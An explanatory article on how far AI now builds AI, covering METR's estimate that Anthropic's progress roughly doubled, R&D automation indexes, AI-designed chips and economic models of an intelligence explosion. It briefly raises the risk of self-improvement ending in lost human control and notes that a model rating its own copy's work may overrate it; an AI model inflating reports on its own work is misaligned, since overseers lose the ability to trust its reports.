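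Some jobs in training are harder to hand over to AI. The Hindustan Times article suggests it may be some time before an AI can negotiate to acquire a collection of scientific papers that nobody has digitised. People also still make the most consequential technical decisions. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, reviewed Anthropic in November 2026. According to a summary by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), METR concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

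### Designing and running experiments

Research differs from debugging because nobody knows in advance whether an idea will work. In April 2026, Anthropic published what it calls the first demonstration of Claude running an open-ended research project from start to finish. Claude studied whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, which matters for safety because people may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than they are.

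The experiment measures how much of the strong model's ability survives when it learns from a weak and often mistaken supervisor. The floor is the weak supervisor's own score. The ceiling is the strong model's score after training on correct answers. The result is the fraction of the gap that a method recovers:

share recovered = (method's score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

In the experiment, two human researchers recovered about 23% of the gap in about a week. A group of Claude agents, which proposed hypotheses, tested them and shared their findings with one another, recovered 97%. If the floor were 60 points and the ceiling 80, for example, the humans' result would be a score of 64.6 and the agents' would be 79.4.

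The agents spent a total of 800 hours on the problem, about ten times as long as two people working ordinary weeks would have spent. But they cost only about $18,000 in computing, or $22.50 an hour. A company that can run many agents at once may not care that each is slower than a good researcher.

People had chosen the problem and written the scoring method, so the agents could score every idea to see whether they were making progress. Their solution also didn't transfer cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic sells. This may be partly because a search that tests many ideas against one score tends to find methods that suit that particular set-up, as the architecture searches did.

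Most research has no number that shows how good a result is, and judging results is a large part of the job. ABC News reports that Thickstun sees only minor improvements, and no big creative leaps, in past attempts to use AI models to train and improve new ones. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, thinks AI companies are now much closer to such leaps.

OpenAI's "automated research intern" also depends on people to define the problem. According to ABC News, the company announced it in September 2026 and described it as a system that works under human direction on clearly specified research tasks, some of which would take an experienced researcher a few days. OpenAI aims to have an automated "researcher" by March 2028.

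### Choosing what to work on

Zitong Yang, who completed a doctorate on self-improving AI at Stanford University in 2026 and was then about to join OpenAI, argues that self-improvement still depends on people for two reasons. First, he told the German magazine Der Spiegel, a truly self-directed system would need only the instruction to develop a superintelligence and would work out the smaller tasks for itself (Schlak, 2026, *Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go “Foom”?*). Today's models can't do this, so people decide which part of the code an AI should improve. Second, models aren't good enough at evaluating their own results, and a system that can't tell whether its new version is better may get stuck after the first round. Yang considers this verification problem the real gap.

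Anthropic has tried to measure one small part of this judgement. It took 129 moments from real research sessions in which a researcher had chosen a direction that turned out to be a detour. It showed Claude models the session up to that point and asked what they would do next. A separate Claude, which could see how the session ended, then judged whether the model's next step or the researcher's was better. The step suggested by Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, was judged better 51% of the time. Mythos Preview reached 64% in April 2026.

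The 64% figure comes from only 129 moments, so its margin of error is about 8 points. A larger problem, which Anthropic acknowledges, is that the company deliberately chose moments when the researcher had gone wrong. When it ran the same test on 127 moments where the researcher's next move was already strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

Combining the two results gives a rough idea of what they mean for everyday research. Suppose researchers go wrong in a fraction p of their decisions. The model would then make the better suggestion this often:

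0.64p + 0.20(1 − p)

This exceeds one half only when p is above about 0.68, so a model with these scores would have the better idea most of the time only if researchers were making a poor choice in more than two thirds of their decisions. The calculation is crude, since many decisions are neither clear mistakes nor clearly strong, but it suggests that Mythos Preview would have been more useful as a second opinion than as a replacement for the researcher.

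The test also covers only the next step within a project. It doesn't measure whether a model would have chosen a worthwhile project, which is Yang's first point. Anthropic accepts that large gaps remain in AI's ability to choose goals, but argues that this may matter less than it seems, because ideas as important as the Transformer arrive years apart and most progress in between comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. If so, AI could do most of the work of building a successor without coming up with an idea of that importance.

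That argument is persuasive about the quantity of work. It is less persuasive about whether people would become unimportant, because a poor choice of direction wastes more effort when thousands of agents follow it. Hiring at Anthropic seems to reflect this. Wilmers and colleagues find that managers there increasingly look for autonomy and judgement, and put less emphasis on technical expertise and the ability to implement a plan.

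### Designing the chips

AI models also help design the processors that later models will run on. Engineers first define a chip's architecture, then write its detailed logic, check it, and arrange the circuits on the silicon. Tom's Hardware's *Silicon is starting to design silicon* compares several companies that have handed different parts of this process to AI.

Google's AlphaChip has the narrowest role. It uses reinforcement learning to place blocks of circuitry on a chip, and Google DeepMind said in 2024 that AlphaChip had contributed to three generations of the company's AI chips. Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, trains models on its own designs and documents to automate some of its engineers' work, but says this is different from autonomous chip design.

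OpenAI went further with a chip called Jalapeño. It says that AI helped to explore possible designs, check the logic and improve the arithmetic circuits, and that going from an initial design to one ready for manufacture took nine months. Compared with human designs, AI-assisted work improved one type of multiplier by 56%, a block for low-precision arithmetic by 21%, and a circuit that adds up results by 10%. Among the larger units, the matrix units, which do most of the arithmetic in a neural network, shrank in area by 10%, and another set of processing units shrank by 8%. As with AlphaEvolve's kernel, the largest percentage gain was in a small component. OpenAI hasn't said that AI invented the architecture.

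The strongest claim comes from Architect Labs, which in August 2026 described a chip called Redwood as almost entirely the work of AI. Two people wrote the specification. The company says its AI then produced and checked the logic and wrote the chip's basic software, all in under two weeks. But nobody has manufactured Redwood. The design runs on a reprogrammable chip used for prototypes, and the claim that it does 3.4 times as much work per watt as a small Nvidia computer is based on a projection of how a manufactured version would perform.

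If Redwood works as described, AI can carry out most of the steps between a specification and a finished design, though people would still provide the specification. Hardware is also a slow route to self-improvement, because a company has to manufacture and install a chip before any model can benefit. Software such as a better training kernel can be in use the same day.

### Measuring the whole process

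Anthropic's R&D Automation Index is meant to combine these different kinds of work into one measure. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that the index uses a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI, from level 0, with no AI involvement, to level 5, with no human involvement. At level 3, AI "collaborates", meaning it can do large parts of a task under close direction. At level 4, it "leads", meaning it can complete most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervises. At level 5, AI alone would identify a problem, decide what to do, build and test a solution, and put it into use.

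In August 2026, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI R&D (level 4), up from less than 1% in February. It collaborated under close direction (level 3) on roughly another two thirds, bringing the share at level 3 or above to more than 90%. The company found no work at level 5. Even when Claude leads a task, a person still supervises it and usually chose it.

Anthropic's own models made the ratings using internal records, such as messages on Slack, the company's chat service, so the company could cover far more work than a team of people could have read. But the records include only what employees wrote down, and a model may overrate work that another copy of it did. The index would be more convincing if outsiders rated a sample of the same tasks and reached similar results.

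The share can also rise without AI taking over work people used to do. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes to reduce a type of error, which the engineer in charge estimated would have taken a person four years. Anthropic gives this as an example of work that wouldn't have happened without AI. Depending on how the index weights tasks, many such projects could raise Claude's share even if employees did as much work as before.

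Other companies have published less. Koray Kavukcuoglu, who took over Google DeepMind in August 2026, said in an interview in November that recursive self-improvement was partly responsible for the company's recent progress. According to unwire.hk, a technology site in Hong Kong, he gave no figure for the size of the effect and said that Google would not give up human oversight entirely. He seems to use the looser definition, in which AI only has to help with the next round of research. Elon Musk was similarly vague in March, when he said that at his company xAI "humans are gradually getting less and less in the loop".

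Even Anthropic's more detailed figures measure who did the work, not how much better the resulting models are. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns AI self improvement could end in lost human control* makes this criticism of the company's June essay, which doesn't separate the gains from AI's work from those due to more computing power, more data and human-led research. An AI system could write nearly all the code for a new model even if most of the model's improvement came from a larger training run.

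In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) argue that tests of what models can do may also fail to reflect how much companies really automate. They propose tracking several other quantities, including the capital share of R&D spending, which is roughly the part spent on things such as computing power rather than labour. That share should rise if agents are replacing researchers. It would also rise if a company bought more chips for larger training runs, so it would need to be read alongside records of what the agents did. Accountants can check the capital share, but nobody outside these companies can yet check a claim that AI "leads" a quarter of the work.

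## Is AI's help making AI progress faster?

AI's help is probably making progress faster at Anthropic, the company where outsiders have examined the question most closely. The main evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks studying the company from the inside. METR estimates that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before October 2025, and thinks AI is responsible for most of the speedup.

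AI R&D acceleration is the factor by which AI progress runs faster than it did in some earlier period. It doesn't measure how much AI contributed, because a company can speed up by hiring better researchers or buying more chips. A company can also hand most of its work to AI without speeding up much. Claude's share of Anthropic's code was more than 80% by May 2026, but we can't tell from that how long people would have taken to write the same code, or whether a shortage of code was holding up the next model.

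### From faster workers to faster progress

In informal Slack polls in October 2026, Anthropic employees using the company's most capable internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, this was double the estimate staff gave for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier.

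A 12-fold gain for workers is compatible with a much smaller gain for the company. Suppose AI makes 80% of a project's work 12 times faster and leaves the other 20% unchanged. By Amdahl's law, the whole project then runs this much faster:

1 / (0.20 + 0.80/12) = 3.75

If AI makes 80% of the work on a project much faster, the remaining 20% takes up most of the time. Even if AI did its part instantly, the project could run at most five times faster.

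Researchers also spend time waiting for computing power. Suppose a project takes 100 days of work, plus 50 days when nobody can do anything useful until the experiments finish.

| Part of the project | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Work that AI makes 12 times faster | 80 days | 6.7 days |
| Work that AI doesn't speed up | 20 days | 20 days |
| Waiting for experiments | 50 days | 50 days |
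| Total | 150 days | 76.7 days |

The project now runs slightly less than twice as fast. These numbers are invented, but they show how a 12-fold gain on most tasks could only roughly double the overall speed. AI can also shorten the waiting time by making training code more efficient, as AlphaEvolve did for Gemini, or lengthen it by proposing more experiments than the company has chips to run.

The 12-fold figure itself is also problematic, because people change what they work on when AI makes some tasks faster. A researcher might spend 32 hours a week designing experiments and 8 hours making charts. If AI makes charts 12 times faster but doesn't help with design, her old week's work now takes 32.7 hours, so she is about 1.2 times as fast. But suppose she starts spending half her 40-hour week on charts because they are now so quick to make. Without AI, those 20 hours of charts would have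 taken 240 hours, and her whole week's work would have taken 260. By that measure, she is 6.5 times as productive. The true gain probably lies between these two figures, depending on how useful the extra charts are.

In a May survey of AI users, METR (2026) tried to deal with this problem by asking separately about speed and about the value of what people produced. It still considers surveys flawed, mainly because people struggle to answer complicated quantitative questions accurately. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) ("Anthropic has not put the brakes on AI"), METR considered the Slack polls very weak evidence because employees answered with little effort and one person's gain is not the same as the company's. In an earlier review, METR (2026) had found similar weaknesses in another survey of Anthropic's staff, including a small sample.

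Experiments that time people with and without AI avoid relying on their own estimates, but they have become hard to run. METR (2026) reported in February that more software developers were declining to join its study because they didn't want to work without AI. AI may help those developers most, so the study probably underestimates the average gain. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which changed who took part, and it couldn't reliably time developers who ran several agents at once. It thinks developers probably gained more from AI in early 2026 than a year earlier, but its data are too weak to show how much more.

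Even a reliable measure of researchers' productivity would not give the speed of AI progress, because models also improve when companies train them with more computing power. If half of a company's past progress came from more computing power and half from better methods, doubling the pace of better methods would speed up total progress by only 50%. To double the total, the methods would have to improve three times as fast. In a report reprinted in German in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* ("AI development is advancing ever faster"), METR writes that a marked acceleration would be surprising because research has diminishing returns and progress depends on growing computing power. Other inputs would probably have to increase a great deal to make up for these limits.

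### What METR found inside Anthropic

METR therefore looked at how fast the models themselves were improving. Its staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, with the equivalent of about two and a half people working full time, and interviewed about fifteen employees. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi, which quotes long passages of the report, METR also saw data on training methods, computing power, headcount, spending on AI agents and the benchmark scores of unreleased models. Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive.

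A company can use a model internally for months before releasing it, so data on released models alone would miss the most recent part of the trend. The latest three unreleased models, which METR's report calls Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, finished training between July and October.

To compare models, METR used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, known as AECI. Indexes of this kind combine scores from many benchmarks into a single scale, which makes it possible to compare an old model with a new one even if they took different tests. METR fitted one trend to Anthropic's models from before October 2025 and another to those since, then compared the slopes:

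acceleration = index points gained per year since October 2025 / points gained per year before

The result was 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, meaning that Anthropic made roughly as much progress in one year as it had previously made in two. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* quotes METR as saying that the company's benchmark progress in the past year appears to match its progress between October 2023 and October 2025.

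The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty within one way of analysing the scores. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable analyses produced estimates from 1.1, which would mean hardly any acceleration, to 2.9. METR's overall judgement, which also draws on evidence it can't publish, is "around twice", but it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3.

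Most of the METR staff on the project reached this view, though the team had disagreements. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. This makes it less likely that METR's expectations biased its conclusion.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute (the computing power used to train models) did not cause the acceleration. Anthropic kept increasing its training compute, but no faster than before, so the extra progress must have come from something else, such as better training methods or better data.

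METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, and it stresses how uncertain this is. The figure is a share of the increase in the rate of progress, not of all progress. If progress runs at twice its old rate, AI would account for 80 percentage points of the 100% increase. Without that help, progress would still run at 1.2 times the old rate, so AI's help would be multiplying it by about 1.7 (2 divided by 1.2). If AI accounted for only half of the acceleration, the factor would be about 1.3. Both calculations leave out any help AI gave before October 2025, because that is already part of the old rate.

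The 80% figure also applies only to October 2026. METR thinks other causes played a large role when progress first sped up in late 2025, and that AI's contribution has grown since. This order makes sense, because a better model can't speed up research until researchers have it and learn to use it well.

According to Anthropic's staff, most of the help comes from AI that assists people rather than AI that works alone. AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own, but researchers told METR they had seen "signs of life" that suggest it might soon. A doubling doesn't require such contributions. If AI assistants let researchers test twice as many good ideas, and there is enough computing power to run the tests, progress could speed up a great deal even with people still making every important decision.

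METR saw no bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. It isn't confident about this, because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as Anthropic supplied more detail.

### How the estimate could be wrong

METR measures the acceleration against Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025, which it acknowledges may have been unusually slow. If Anthropic's normal rate was a quarter higher than the one METR measured, the acceleration would be about 1.5 times instead of 1.9.

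Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, make the baseline harder to choose. Epoch AI examined four measures of AI capability across developers and found that progress on three of them sped up when these models appeared. Two separate trends fitted those three measures best, with reasoning models making a one-off jump and then improving roughly two to three times as fast as other models. The fourth, based on a set of unusual programming tasks called WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration.

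Anthropic released its first reasoning model in February 2025, partway through METR's baseline period, so the earlier rate may mix a slow trend with a faster one. Epoch's finding shows that progress can double or triple for reasons that have little to do with AI's help, since AI was writing only a small part of Anthropic's code when reasoning models arrived. METR's figure for the share due to AI therefore depends on ruling out another change of this kind, which the published benchmark scores can't do.

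A sudden jump can also look like a faster trend. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), a series of comments on the forum LessWrong, redraws METR's chart in several ways. On METR's recent trend, Anthropic's models gain about 29 index points a year, which implies that they gained about 15 a year before. If they had kept gaining 15 points a year but also made a single jump of 6 points when the company introduced the Mythos family of models, they would have gained 21 points that year. That would look like a 1.4-fold acceleration, even though the models would have been improving no faster after the jump than before it.

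dprkay finds that a jump alone doesn't fit the data, which now include the unreleased models. A jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before fits quite well, however. This would still be a considerable acceleration, but part of METR's 1.9 would be a one-off gain that may not happen again. With so few models on the chart, it is hard to tell these possibilities apart.

The estimate fell from 1.9 to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers, not just Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny, METR offers two possible reasons for the gap: the scores of Anthropic's earlier models may have been too low, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. Anthropic may also really have sped up more than the others, in which case both estimates could be correct, but 1.9 would be a poor guide to the industry as a whole.

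METR's estimate covers only well-specified tasks, because a program must be able to check the answers in a benchmark. Developers can also train models directly on such tasks, so scores may rise faster than performance on work without a clear right answer. Even code that passes its tests may not be useful. One study listed in METR's *Notes* found that software maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified.

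Other problems could make the estimate too low. METR notes that some growth rates seem to have risen further recently, and that AECI has sometimes grown more slowly than models' real-world impact. The best models already solve most of the problems in Anthropic's benchmarks, so the scores may not fully reflect further improvements. METR's own tests have a similar difficulty. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the skills most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

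### The evidence that Anthropic removed

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic could remove any non-public information before publication. According to METR, Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Bot Mutiny lists the missing material as key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR was allowed to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material.

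The public benchmark scores are therefore only part of METR's case, and perhaps not the strongest part. The evidence that isn't public might make the conclusion more convincing, but METR says that much of it can plausibly be interpreted in several ways, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's are unsure how to put it together. Readers have to trust METR's judgement on questions that the benchmark scores don't answer, such as how much of the acceleration AI caused.

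Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, defended the redactions in a post that ETV Bharat reproduces. He accepts that they make METR's work harder to check. But he argues that publicly explaining what is driving the speed-up would be commercially damaging and would give other developers a "roadmap" for going faster, which would increase the risks METR is worried about. He thinks Anthropic made the right decision, though the company is still weighing the pros and cons.

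This argument is convincing for technical details such as training methods, which competitors could copy. It is less convincing for summary figures, such as how quickly training is becoming more efficient, although competitors could use even these to decide where to look for gains. A second group could also check the evidence without publishing it, by examining it under the same confidentiality rules and reporting whether it agreed with METR. Mowshowitz supports the more forceful option of having the US Congress demand the full report.

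METR takes no payment for its assessments, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for this one. METR also disclosed that a team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict reviewed the person's work. It admits that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. Partway through the project, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety work and making models more capable. METR had not yet reached a conclusion, so the report doesn't cover it.

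### Anthropic's own estimates

In August, Anthropic reported a significant speed-up from AI, but less than a doubling. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a less definite, confidential version of the same report. Its central estimate was just below two, which the company thought was more likely to be too high than too low, though it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR used figures from the confidential version to calculate that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two". Anthropic's published estimates rose during the autumn.

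Later estimates appeared in system cards, the technical documents that Anthropic publishes with its models. According to Mowshowitz, the card for Claude Opus 5.5 put the speed-up at 1.5 or more, and the card for Claude Haiku 5.5 put it at about 1.7. METR explains that its figure of 1.9 is higher than the Haiku estimate because it includes newer, unreleased models. The similarity between 1.7 and 1.9 is only weak confirmation, because both figures come from Anthropic's index and largely from the same models, so an error in the baseline would affect both.

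McCandlish said on 5 November that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up research. He promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis "in the coming weeks", but none appears to have been published by late November. The report would be most useful if it explained how Anthropic separates AI's contribution from other causes, because METR's public version includes little detail about this.

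### What code output implies about researchers

Another way to estimate AI's effect is to look at how much code engineers merge. Anthropic's typical engineer now merges eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the true productivity gain. In a July METR note, Thomas Kwa argues that, under standard economic assumptions, the increase still implies that coding agents alone make individual researchers more than twice as productive.

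A simple economic model shows how an eightfold increase in code could lead to a much smaller gain in research. Suppose research output depends on code and on other inputs, such as ideas and computing power, and the other inputs stay fixed:

gain in research output = (gain in code)ᵃ

The exponent a, between 0 and 1, represents how much code matters. If a is one third, eight times as much code doubles research output, since 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. If a is 0.2, the same increase in code raises research output by only about 50%. The answer depends heavily on a, which is hard to measure, and on whether the extra lines are as useful as the old ones.

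Kwa's estimate also covers individual researchers, not Anthropic's overall progress. A researcher who is twice as productive may still have to wait for the same experiments. The note is more useful as a check on METR's result. If AI had made researchers only 10% more productive, it would be hard to believe that AI had caused most of a doubling in the company's progress.

METR has also used records of people working with AI to estimate how much time it saves. METR researcher Amy Deng studied 5,305 sessions in which the organization's technical staff used Claude Code, to see whether she could use them to set an upper limit on the productivity gain. An upper limit is the natural thing to look for because people give AI some tasks they would never have spent their own time on, like the researcher's extra charts.

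### Signs of acceleration at OpenAI

In November, OpenAI released figures for how well 13 of its models, beginning with GPT-3.5, predict text from a fixed sample of the company's own code. The measure, called log-perplexity, is a form of training loss, so lower is better. OpenAI measured it on the base models, before the later training that turns them into useful assistants. Cotra and Denain (2026) find in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, roughly seven times as fast.

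This suggests that Anthropic is not the only company that sped up in 2026, but it doesn't mean that OpenAI's overall progress is seven times faster. thezvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. GPT-5.2 is far more capable, so most of the progress in those years must have come from later training, which this measure leaves out. When a measure had barely been improving, even a moderate improvement looks like a large acceleration.

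The data may also contain measurement errors. OpenAI admits that its sample of code is small, and the philosopher Toby Ord worries that the curve's shape may be an artefact. One possible cause is that OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the software that cuts text into pieces, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Longer pieces are harder to predict, so if OpenAI didn't correct for this, the change could hide some of the early progress and make later progress look faster. But the change happened in 2024, so it could not easily explain why the loss began to fall quickly in 2026.

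Even if the acceleration is real, the figures don't show what caused it. Either a larger training run or a better method could lower the loss, and an AI system may or may not have helped find the method. METR could rule out faster growth in training compute at Anthropic because it saw the company's internal records, but nobody outside OpenAI can rule it out there from a chart of 13 scores.

### Slower progress on real work

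In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam uses data from inside OpenAI and Google to argue that benchmarks exaggerate how capable AI has become. He looks at the length of real research tasks that models can complete, measured by how long a person would need to do them. At OpenAI, the length of tasks that models could complete with an 80% success rate grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's benchmark trend had predicted. It also grew more slowly than in AI 2027, a well-known scenario in which AI research soon becomes fully automated. Naam finds that the gap is widening.

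Naam's data are closer to the work that matters for building a successor, which often has unclear goals and no automatic check. But they don't directly contradict METR's estimate, because he compares real progress with forecasts of very rapid progress. AI could fall well short of those forecasts and still be improving faster than it did in 2024. He also uses little or no data from Anthropic, because the company hasn't released figures as detailed as OpenAI's. Four months is also a short period, and employees may give better models harder tasks, which would hold down the success rate even if the models were improving a lot.

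Both could be right if models are improving quickly on tasks with clear answers and more slowly on messy ones. AI would then speed up the parts of research that people can specify and check, while the other parts took up a growing share of the time, like the unchanged 20% in the 100-day project. Further speedup would depend increasingly on whether AI learned to do those parts too.

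## Under what conditions would self-improvement keep accelerating?

Anthropic's progress seems to have roughly doubled in pace, but a process can speed up once and then hold its new rate or slow down again. The expectation that machines improving machines would keep speeding up goes back to I. J. Good's 1965 argument, which runs as follows:

1. An ultraintelligent machine would, by definition, far surpass any person at every intellectual activity.
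2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines, and there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion.

The premises support the claim that such a machine could design better machines than people can, but not the claim that an intelligence explosion would follow. Suppose the first machine designs one that is 10% better, which designs one that is 5% better, and the gain keeps halving. Every machine would build a better successor, but none would ever be more than about 21% better than the first. Good's conclusion needs a further premise, that each gain in ability leads to at least as large a further gain, and only evidence about research can show whether that is true. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) make the same criticism in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. They argue that even if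 AI did all the research, an explosion might not follow if ideas become harder to find or if research runs short of something else it needs.

### When each doubling comes sooner than the last

Economists have a standard model of this problem, which Charles Jones developed in 1995 to describe innovation in general. Applied to AI, it has two main quantities. S is the level of AI software, such as how much useful work a fixed set of chips can do, and R is the amount of research effort:

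growth rate of S = c · R^λ · S^(−β)

The constant c sets the overall pace. The exponent λ measures how well added effort converts into progress, and it is usually below 1 because researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent β measures how fast ideas get harder to find as the software improves.

If people do all the research and their number stays the same, growth slows as S rises. This matches experience in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, where steady progress has required more and more research effort. AI software is unusual because it can do research itself. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. So if AI does all the research, R rises in step with S, and the equation becomes:

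growth rate of S = c · S^(λ−β)

Growth then accelerates when λ is greater than β. Take λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, and suppose that S first doubles in 12 months. The doubled research effort raises the growth rate by about 52%, and the harder ideas lower it by about 24%. Growth is therefore about 15% faster overall, so the second doubling takes 10.4 months and the third takes 9.1 months. If β is 0.8 instead, the harder ideas lower the growth rate by about 43%, which more than cancels the gain from the extra effort. Each doubling then takes 1.15 times as long as the last.

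Self-improvement can keep accelerating even as ideas get harder to find, if the workforce grows fast enough to make up for it. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) distinguishes the work an improvement requires from the calendar time it takes. Each improvement can require more work than the last and still arrive sooner, if enough additional work gets done each month.

Both cases also assume that research needs only labour. Suppose that it depends equally on AI labour and on a stock of computing power for experiments, and that this stock is fixed:

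R = √(AI labour × computing power)

Doubling the AI labour now raises research effort by only 41%, which has the same effect as halving λ to 0.3. That is below the β of 0.4, so the case that was accelerating now slows down, with each doubling taking 1.07 times as long as the last.

| Case | Each doubling compared with the last | Fifth doubling | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
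| AI labour only, λ = 0.6, β = 0.4 | 0.87 times as long | 6.9 months | 3.4 months | 5.8 years |
| AI labour only, λ = 0.6, β = 0.8 | 1.15 times as long | 20.9 months | 41.8 months | 20.2 years |
| Fixed computing power, λ halved to 0.3, β = 0.4 | 1.07 times as long | 15.8 months | 22.4 months | 13.9 years |

Ten doublings would make the software about a thousand times better, so even the cases where progress slows down involve a great deal of it. But small changes in the exponents determine whether progress speeds up or slows down, and nobody has measured the exponents well.

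### Is the feedback strong enough yet?

Cunningham, an economist at METR, and his eight co-authors tried to estimate the strength of the loop as it is now, with AI doing only part of the research. They look for a "self-sustaining acceleration", meaning that progress would keep speeding up even if companies added no staff, chips or other outside inputs. Their condition multiplies three links:

return to research × research effort gained from better AI × AI ability gained from better algorithms > 1

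Each link is an elasticity, the percentage by which one quantity rises when another rises by 1%. The return to research corresponds to λ divided by β in the model above. Cunningham and colleagues estimate it at about 1, because the efficiency of AI algorithms and the inputs to AI research have both roughly tripled each year. For the third link, they measure ability on the Epoch Capabilities Index and estimate that making algorithms about 2.7 times as efficient adds 6.5 points. The middle link must therefore be at least 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15, which means each additional point on the index has to make AI research at least about 15% more productive.

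Cunningham and colleagues compare two Claude models to see whether AI meets this threshold. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when it wasn't clear that AI made engineers any faster. More recently, Anthropic's engineers estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, so the researchers conclude that the feedback isn't yet strong enough to sustain itself, though it seems to be getting stronger.

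The 9% is probably too high, since it relies on employees' own estimates and assumes that research speeds up as much as engineers do. But the 15% threshold is also uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues cite one estimate that algorithms become ten times as efficient each year, rather than three times. With that figure and all else unchanged, the threshold falls to about 7%, and 9% would be enough. Other evidence points towards a higher threshold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used for internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If research inputs are now growing much faster than before, the same progress implies a lower return on them.

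The 9% is also an average over more than a year, and the newest models may add more per point than earlier ones did. Anthropic's staff later estimated that AI makes them 12 times as productive, but this doesn't show whether newer models add more per point, because the models they were using probably scored higher too. In a note on the paper, two of its co-authors call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft (METR, 2026). They are most uncertain about how much a more capable model speeds up the search for better algorithms, and they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

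In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Ramez Naam calculates that the loop would need to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, a much larger gap than the one between 9% and 15%, which is less than a factor of two. He still expects very rapid progress and accepts that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

### What full automation could change

A self-improvement loop that is too weak to keep accelerating while people do much of the research could become strong enough once AI does all of it. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) examines this possibility. Its 22 authors include modern neural network pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. They agree that AI hasn't yet made research productive enough to trigger an intelligence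 explosion, but think the newest systems are probably approaching that point.

One estimate focuses on software, which is a faster route to self-improvement than hardware. By this estimate, one leading developer's present computing power could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers if expert-level AI cost about as much to run as today's systems. The leading companies now employ thousands. At the current rate of efficiency improvements, this AI workforce could then grow 100-fold in months or years. The number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much.

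Whether such a workforce would keep speeding up progress depends on the return to research, which Chan and colleagues call r. If r is above 1, the growth in AI labour outweighs the growing difficulty of finding ideas. They cite central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9, based on past progress in three areas of AI research. They calculate that if r stayed in that range after full automation and nothing else slowed research, the pace of progress would increase tenfold within about a year and a half.

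The accelerating case in the table has an r of 1.5, which is within this range, but would take about seven years to become ten times as fast. The ratio r determines whether growth speeds up, but how quickly it speeds up also depends on the starting pace and the sizes of λ and β. A forecast of months rather than years therefore needs more evidence than an r above 1.

The estimates of r could also fall below 1 if computing power limits research. If research depended equally on AI labour and a fixed stock of chips, r would be halved, and the range would become 0.6 to 0.95. Chan and colleagues suggest imagining that companies had only a tenth of their human researchers, in which case progress would probably slow dramatically. That is a good reason to think researchers matter now, but it doesn't show that having ten times as many would help as much as losing nine tenths would hurt. Once a laboratory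 has enough researchers to keep its chips busy, any more would have to wait for chips.

### Would experiments run short of computing power?

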